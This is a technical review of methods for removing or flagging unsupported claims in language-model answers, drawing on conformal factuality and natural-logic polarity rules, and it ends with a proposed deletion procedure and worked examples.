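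In tests on maths problems where models could reason further before giving a final answer, deleting steps afterwards turned 39–77% of originally correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model and dataset. Stopping early did this to 3–45%. Some of these figures rest on only 50 questions. Stopping early avoids gaps in the middle of an argument, but it could still cut off a qualification the model was about to add.

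*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that checks scientific reasoning as the model writes it. When a step fails, the model tries another continuation from the steps that passed. The paper adopts the assumption that a valid deduction stays valid when verified facts are added. This is true of strict logical deduction but not of everyday inference. For example, a reader may conclude from "Unpaid fines double after 14 days" that a certain driver's fine has doubled, and then learn that the driver is exempt.

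These methods also require correctly identifying which statements depend on which others. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) tests for dependencies by changing one premise at a time and observing whether GPT-4o's later steps change. On 50 logic puzzles, this found all 150 dependencies on premises that determine what a step concludes about its subject. It missed 33 others, all on premises that introduce the subject, such as "Alex is a wumpus". If a dependency graph missed the same kind of dependency, a system could delete the sentence that introduces Alex and keep the sentences that depend on it.

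### Later methods that judge claims separately

Much recent work still judges each claim separately. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares each claim only with the reference. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) derives its ideal deletion rule by assuming that each claim's truth is independent of the others', although it uses that assumption only as a benchmark.

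*IntroConformal* (2026), which checks descriptions of images, instead guarantees a limit on the average share of false claims among those that remain. With a limit of 10%, every answer could consist of nine true claims and one false one, whereas conformal factuality with the same limit would allow an error in at most one answer in ten.

High targets can leave little to read. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested systems that search several times, with each search building on the last. It filtered the resulting claims separately, even though each search depends on earlier ones. With a 95% target, 95.8–97.2% of answers had no unsupported claims, depending on the model and dataset. But only 4–31% of the claims remained, and only 9.7–51.4% of answers had any content left.

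Empty answers count as successes, so all the failures are answers that still have content. In the setting where 9.7% of answers had content, between 2.8% and 4.2% of all answers failed, so 29–43% of the answers with content contained an unsupported claim, even though the system met its 95% target.

The guarantee can also fail outright. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from smaller models. The share of correct answers often fell below the target, most clearly in maths. It dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the checked examples restored the target but left many more answers empty.

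*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) has a model make claims less specific instead of deleting them. The rewrites become steadily safer only if each one follows from the one before. An instruction to be "less specific" does not ensure this when the claim contains "no". For example, changing "no patients over 65 had side effects" to "no patients had side effects" makes the description of the patients vaguer but the claim stronger.

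## Ways to delete safely

One way to avoid a bad deletion is to find the polarity of the marked words before removing them. *Leveraging Linguistic Structure For Open Domain Information Extraction* (Angeli, Johnson Premkumar and Manning, 2015) describes a system that does this, though not for fact-checking. It turns ordinary text into short statements such as (Obama; born in; Hawaii). Other programs can do more with "Heinz Fischer visits the US" than with "Heinz Fischer of Austria visits the US", so the system deletes as many words as it can without making a true sentence false.

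### Deleting only where logic allows

A trained classifier first splits each long sentence into clauses that can stand alone. The system then shortens each clause:

1. It finds operators such as "all", "no" and "many" and works out which words each one affects. This determines whether a word is in an upward, downward or non-monotone position. Without an operator, every position is upward.
2. It classifies each grammatical link between a word and something that depends on it, according to what deleting the dependent part would do. Deleting "cute" from "cute rabbit" makes the phrase more general. Deleting "about" from "about 200" makes it more specific. Deleting "Fido" from "Fido runs" does neither and leaves nonsense.
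3. It allows a deletion only if the effect suits the position. A deletion that makes a phrase more general needs an upward position.
4. It never deletes an adjective on Nayak and colleagues' list, such as "fake". This is a cautious rule, because the list also includes harmless words such as "historic".
5. It scores the deletion of prepositional phrases and direct objects by how often they accompany the verb.

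The system can safely shorten "All rabbits eat fresh vegetables" to "rabbits eat vegetables", because "fresh" is in the predicate of "all", an upward position, where a more general term keeps the sentence true. It cannot safely shorten "All young rabbits drink milk" to "rabbits drink milk", because "young" limits which rabbits the sentence covers. It should not shorten "No house cats have rabies" to "cats have rabies" or "house cats have rabies".

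The scores deal with a different problem. "Alice played baseball on Sunday" can lose "baseball", but "Obama signed the bill on Sunday" can't lose "the bill" without sounding incomplete. The score for a deletion is

s = 1 − min(1, p/K)

Here p is the share of cases in which a phrase of that type appears in a similar context, as counted in a large collection of English books. K is 1/3, so a phrase that appears at least a third of the time counts as essential. Suppose phrases with "on" accompany "Obama signed the bill" in 10% of cases. Then p/K is 0.3, and deleting "on Friday" scores 0.7. If the share were 40%, p/K would exceed 1 and the score would be zero. The system multiplies the scores of all its deletions by each other and by a score for the clause split, so two deletions at 0.7 contribute a factor of 0.49.

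Counts for an exact context are often missing. When they are, the system tries less and less specific contexts, ending with the verb alone. If it finds no counts for any of them, it allows deleting a prepositional phrase but not a direct object.

A high score means the shorter sentence probably sounds complete, not that it is true. "On Friday" could also score well in "Nobody signed the bill on Friday", and only the polarity rules would stop the system from deleting it and leaving "Nobody signed the bill".

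Angeli and colleagues tested the system on a 2013 competition to find facts about given people and organisations, such as where someone was born. Its F1 was 22.7, compared with 19.6 for the University of Washington's entry. The gain came from finding more facts (recall of 13.9% against 11.4%), while precision was lower (61.9% against 69.8%).

This result does not isolate the effect of the logic, because the two entries also differed in how they extracted statements, identified names and worked out what pronouns referred to. In a closer comparison, the researchers ran an older extraction program, Ollie, in their own framework with the same extra rules for phrases like "IBM CEO Rometty", and it also scored 19.6. But the new system differed from Ollie in its clause splitter as well as its deletion rules, and the researchers did not test it with only the polarity rules switched off.

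The scoring also counted a fact as correct whichever document it came from, so a bad deletion that happened to produce a true fact would have earned a point. Sentences about birthplaces and employers are mostly affirmative, so the polarity rules probably rarely applied.

### Inference with marked polarity

Later tools mark polarity throughout a sentence. *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees* (2021) describes its own marker and two earlier ones: a version of NatLog in Stanford's language software, and ccg2mono, which builds on van Benthem's work. All three start from a parse, an analysis of the sentence's grammatical structure, and attach an arrow to each word, as in "every↑ linguist↓ swims↑".

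*MonaLog* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses these arrows to generate sentences that must be true if the original is. It treats a noun with an adjective, prepositional phrase or relative clause as more specific than the noun alone, so it can drop such words where the arrow points up and add them where it points down. To judge whether one sentence follows from another, it makes up to two replacements in the first and checks whether the second is among the results.

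On SICK, a collection of about 10,000 sentence pairs, MonaLog was right 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for BERT. But it mostly erred by missing valid inferences. On a partly corrected version of SICK, 98.5% of the entailments it accepted were valid, although it found only about half of the valid ones. MonaLog first converts passive sentences into active ones, but other differences in grammatical structure still caused it to miss valid pairs. A claim keeps nearly the same structure after words are deleted, so MonaLog should miss fewer safe deletions than these figures suggest.

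However, MonaLog's rule for adjectives has no exceptions, so it would treat a fake gun as a kind of gun. The 2015 system's list prevents this.

*NeuralLog* (Chen, Gao and Moss, 2021) combines polarity rules with a neural network that recognises paraphrases. It searches for a series of valid edits that turn one sentence into another. For example, it deletes "with a red helmet" and "blue" from "A motorcyclist with a red helmet is riding a blue motorcycle down the road", then rephrases the rest as "A motorcyclist is riding a motorbike along a roadway".

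NeuralLog's accuracy on SICK was 90.3%. It fell to 74.7% without the polarity rules and to 71.4% without the paraphrase network. On MED, Yanaka and colleagues' test of upward and downward inferences, NeuralLog scored 93.4% overall and 93.9% on the downward pairs. BERT scored only 70.3% on those pairs, even with extra training.

This approach has an advantage on MED, because the rules of monotonicity determined the dataset's correct answers. The score is good evidence that a program can find the polarity of words in fairly short sentences, but weaker evidence about constructions that the rules don't cover. Many of NeuralLog's errors on SICK came from the parser. For example, it split "A black, red, white and pink dress is being worn by a woman" into two separate structures. A polarity mark based on a wrong parse may also be wrong.

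### Fact-checking with proofs

Natural logic can also compare a claim with a source. In *ProoFVer* (2021), Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos train a language model to write a proof in steps, each of which pairs words from the claim with words from the evidence and labels the relation between them. If the claim calls a work a short story and the evidence calls it a novel, the label is alternation, since nothing can be both. Applying a fixed set of rules to the labels in sequence then gives the verdict, in this case that the evidence refutes the claim.

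The verdict depends only on the labels, so readers can see which step led to it. People who saw the proofs predicted the system's verdicts correctly 82% of the time, compared with 69% for people who saw only the evidence. ProoFVer's accuracy on the FEVER test set was about 79%, the highest on the public ranking at the time. On a variant designed to expose shortcuts, it scored 81.7%, and the next best system 68.5%.

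But a proof of this kind doesn't necessarily account for polarity. To create training examples, Krishna and colleagues initially labeled deletions as making a claim more general, unless the deleted words included a negation. They didn't consider the rest of the sentence, so deleting "on the higher dose" would get the same label after "no" as after "some". A later filter rejected label sequences that led to the wrong verdict, which may have removed some of these errors.

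The finished system also mishandled some operators. Given evidence that the television series *Psych* is a comedy drama, it accepted the claim that *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy" because it had labelled "neither" and "nor" as two negations, which cancelled out. It also accepted the claim that a song "is mistakenly attributed" to the artist who released it, and it produced the same labels when "mistakenly" was removed.

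A correct verdict can also rest on a faulty proof. *QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) chooses each label by asking a language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether one phrase is a paraphrase of another. People who checked 114 labels from QA-NatVer and ProoFVer judged 87.8% of QA-NatVer's correct, but only 63.4% of ProoFVer's. Yet ProoFVer, which had more than 140,000 training claims compared with QA-NatVer's 32, gave more accurate verdicts on FEVER, at 78.5% compared with 64.0% for QA-NatVer, or 70.3% with a stronger language model. An editor that used ProoFVer's labels to decide what to delete could therefore make many more mistakes than the accuracy of ProoFVer's verdicts suggests.

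The choice of span also matters. One claim is that a writer "was incapable of writing", but the evidence mentions four books she wrote. If a system splits the phrase into "was incapable" and "of writing", neither piece has a clear relation to the evidence. QA-NatVer therefore tries spans of several lengths, and its accuracy fell by almost eight points without this feature.

*Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) describes a method that generates proofs without being trained on any. With Llama 3 8B, a small language model, its average accuracy on four English datasets was 59.9%. Asking the same model directly for a verdict gave 62.7%, although the proofs did better on two of the four datasets. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate such proofs could be today.

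Numbers and dates remain difficult for natural logic. ProoFVer could not refute a claim that North Vietnam existed only "from 1934 to 1940", because it compared the years one by one instead of treating them as a period. *TabVer* (2024) adds arithmetic to the proofs so they can use figures from tables.

### A procedure for deleting unsupported words

The following procedure combines these methods with the rules of monotonicity, but no study has tested it as a whole. It starts with a claim, a source and the words a checker has marked as unsupported.

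1. Find the polarity of the marked words. Also check whether they contain an operator or another expression that can't be dropped, such as "alleged", "refused to" or "may".
2. If the words are in an upward position and only narrow what they modify, delete them.
3. If the position is downward or non-monotone, or the words contain such an expression, don't delete them on their own. Drop the whole claim, restate it or flag it.
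4. Check that both the original claim and the source entail any new sentence. If either check fails, return to step 3.
5. Check the surrounding sentences, especially later ones that refer back to the deleted words.
6. Show readers what changed, and keep the original.

Polarity marking and the entailment check in step 4 partly duplicate each other, which is useful because they fail for different reasons. Polarity marking depends on the parse and on a list of operators, while entailment models sometimes accept a shortened sentence merely because its words are familiar. If their errors were independent, and polarity marking missed 10% of bad deletions and the entailment model missed 20%, both would miss only 2%. In practice the errors would overlap, since a confusing sentence can cause both to fail.

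An editor should remove formatting before checking a deletion, because list markers can change the result of an entailment check. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) describes ELIDE, a system that hides repeated passages in a model's answer if an entailment model finds that the visible text already entails them. In one control test, the entailment model gave a duplicated list item a 0.9% probability of following from its copy when both had list markers, and 99.5% without the markers. ELIDE also logs every omission with the scores that justified it, which would suit step 6.

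In step 3, a "whole claim" means a complete statement, not just an "unless" clause, together with any separate sentence that restricts it.

### Three claims, step by step

The table applies the procedure to the two seizure claims and a conditional. The trial report again gives two seizures among 200 patients but not the doses. The source for the conditional is a manual for a pump with two modes. According to the manual, an alarm sounds if the pump fails in one of these modes, but the manual doesn't specify which mode or how quickly the alarm sounds.

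| Claim | Marked words and position | Action | New sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some patients on the higher dose had seizures. | "on the higher dose": upward | Delete | Some patients had seizures. |
| No patient on the higher dose had a seizure. | "on the higher dose": downward | Restate, flag or drop | At most two patients on the higher dose had seizures. |
| If the pump fails in automatic mode, the alarm sounds within ten seconds. | "in automatic mode": downward; "within ten seconds": upward | Delete "within ten seconds"; restate, flag or drop the rest | In at least one mode, the alarm sounds if the pump fails. |

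In each case, the new sentence follows from both the original claim and the source. Deleting both marked phrases from the conditional would have left "If the pump fails, the alarm sounds", which covers both modes and is broader than the manual supports.

Step 5 can catch problems even after a good deletion. Suppose the model followed the claim containing "some" with "All of them recovered." "Them" originally meant the patients on the higher dose who had seizures, but after the deletion it means every patient who had a seizure. The second sentence now makes a stronger claim even though the editor didn't change it, so a verifier has to check it again in its new context.

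The restatement of the claim with "no" passes both entailment checks, but "At most two patients on the higher dose had seizures" may lead readers to assume that at least one did. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of formal methods in fact-checking, cites an argument that a logically sound claim can still mislead because readers infer more than it states. A note would be clearer here: "The source reports two seizures but does not give the patients' doses."

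### Deleting, flagging or rewriting

Flagging preserves what the model wrote, which matters to anyone judging the model as well as the facts. It also avoids adding errors to the text. But it leaves work for the reader, and it does little good if the answer goes straight to a program that ignores flags.

When unsupported words are in a downward or non-monotone position, highlighting the whole claim and giving the reason is safer, because readers may trust any words left unhighlighted.

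Some claims need a rewrite because deleting words cannot turn "no" into "at most two", or "refused to pay" into "did not pay". A rewrite can keep supported information that deleting the whole claim would remove. In the Leiden experiment, rewriting kept the most text, but deleting whole claims left fewer answers with unsupported content. A rewrite can also introduce facts that are in neither the claim nor the source, so it needs the same two entailment checks. If the source entails the new sentence but the original claim does not, the editor should label the sentence as an addition, not present it as the model's statement.

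Research on making offensive text less harmful has found a similar trade-off. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) reports that a small edit can remove an offensive word but leave the harmful message, while a full rewrite can change the writer's position more than necessary. In one example, a small substitution kept most of the words but reversed the writer's stance. The size of an edit and the similarity of the two texts therefore don't show whether the edit is safe.

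For words in an upward position, deletion is usually best because it keeps the rest of the claim and adds nothing. For words in other positions, flagging is better if a person will read the answer; otherwise, dropping the whole claim is better. Rewriting is worth the extra risk mainly when the claim contains something the reader needs.

### Costs and remaining failures

The extra computing time should be modest. On the same hardware, an ordinary classifier took 21 minutes to judge the 19,998 claims in FEVER's development set, QA-NatVer took 89 minutes, and ProoFVer took 185 minutes, or about half a second per claim. The proposed procedure would need a parse and two entailment checks for most edits, plus checks on any sentences that refer back.

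Losing information could be a bigger problem. The procedure doesn't allow simply deleting marked words in a downward position, so an editor that can't flag or rewrite the claim has to remove all of it. Strict checks would also reject some good deletions. No study has measured how often either would happen in real answers.

The procedure starts from the words the checker marks, so it would miss errors in claims where the checker marks nothing. This can happen when a claim lacks a restriction that the source contains.

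If the list of operators lacks an expression like "innocent of", the program may treat an unsafe deletion as safe. The entailment check might still catch the error, but then the result depends on a single model.

Formal checks can also create too much confidence. Kekatos and colleagues warn that when a system mistranslates a claim into logic, a valid proof becomes a "confidently wrong certificate", because it proves something other than the original claim. Polarity marks avoid the translation, but they are correct only for the parse that produced them. If an editor can't tell which reading of an ambiguous sentence the writer meant, it should leave the sentence alone and flag it.
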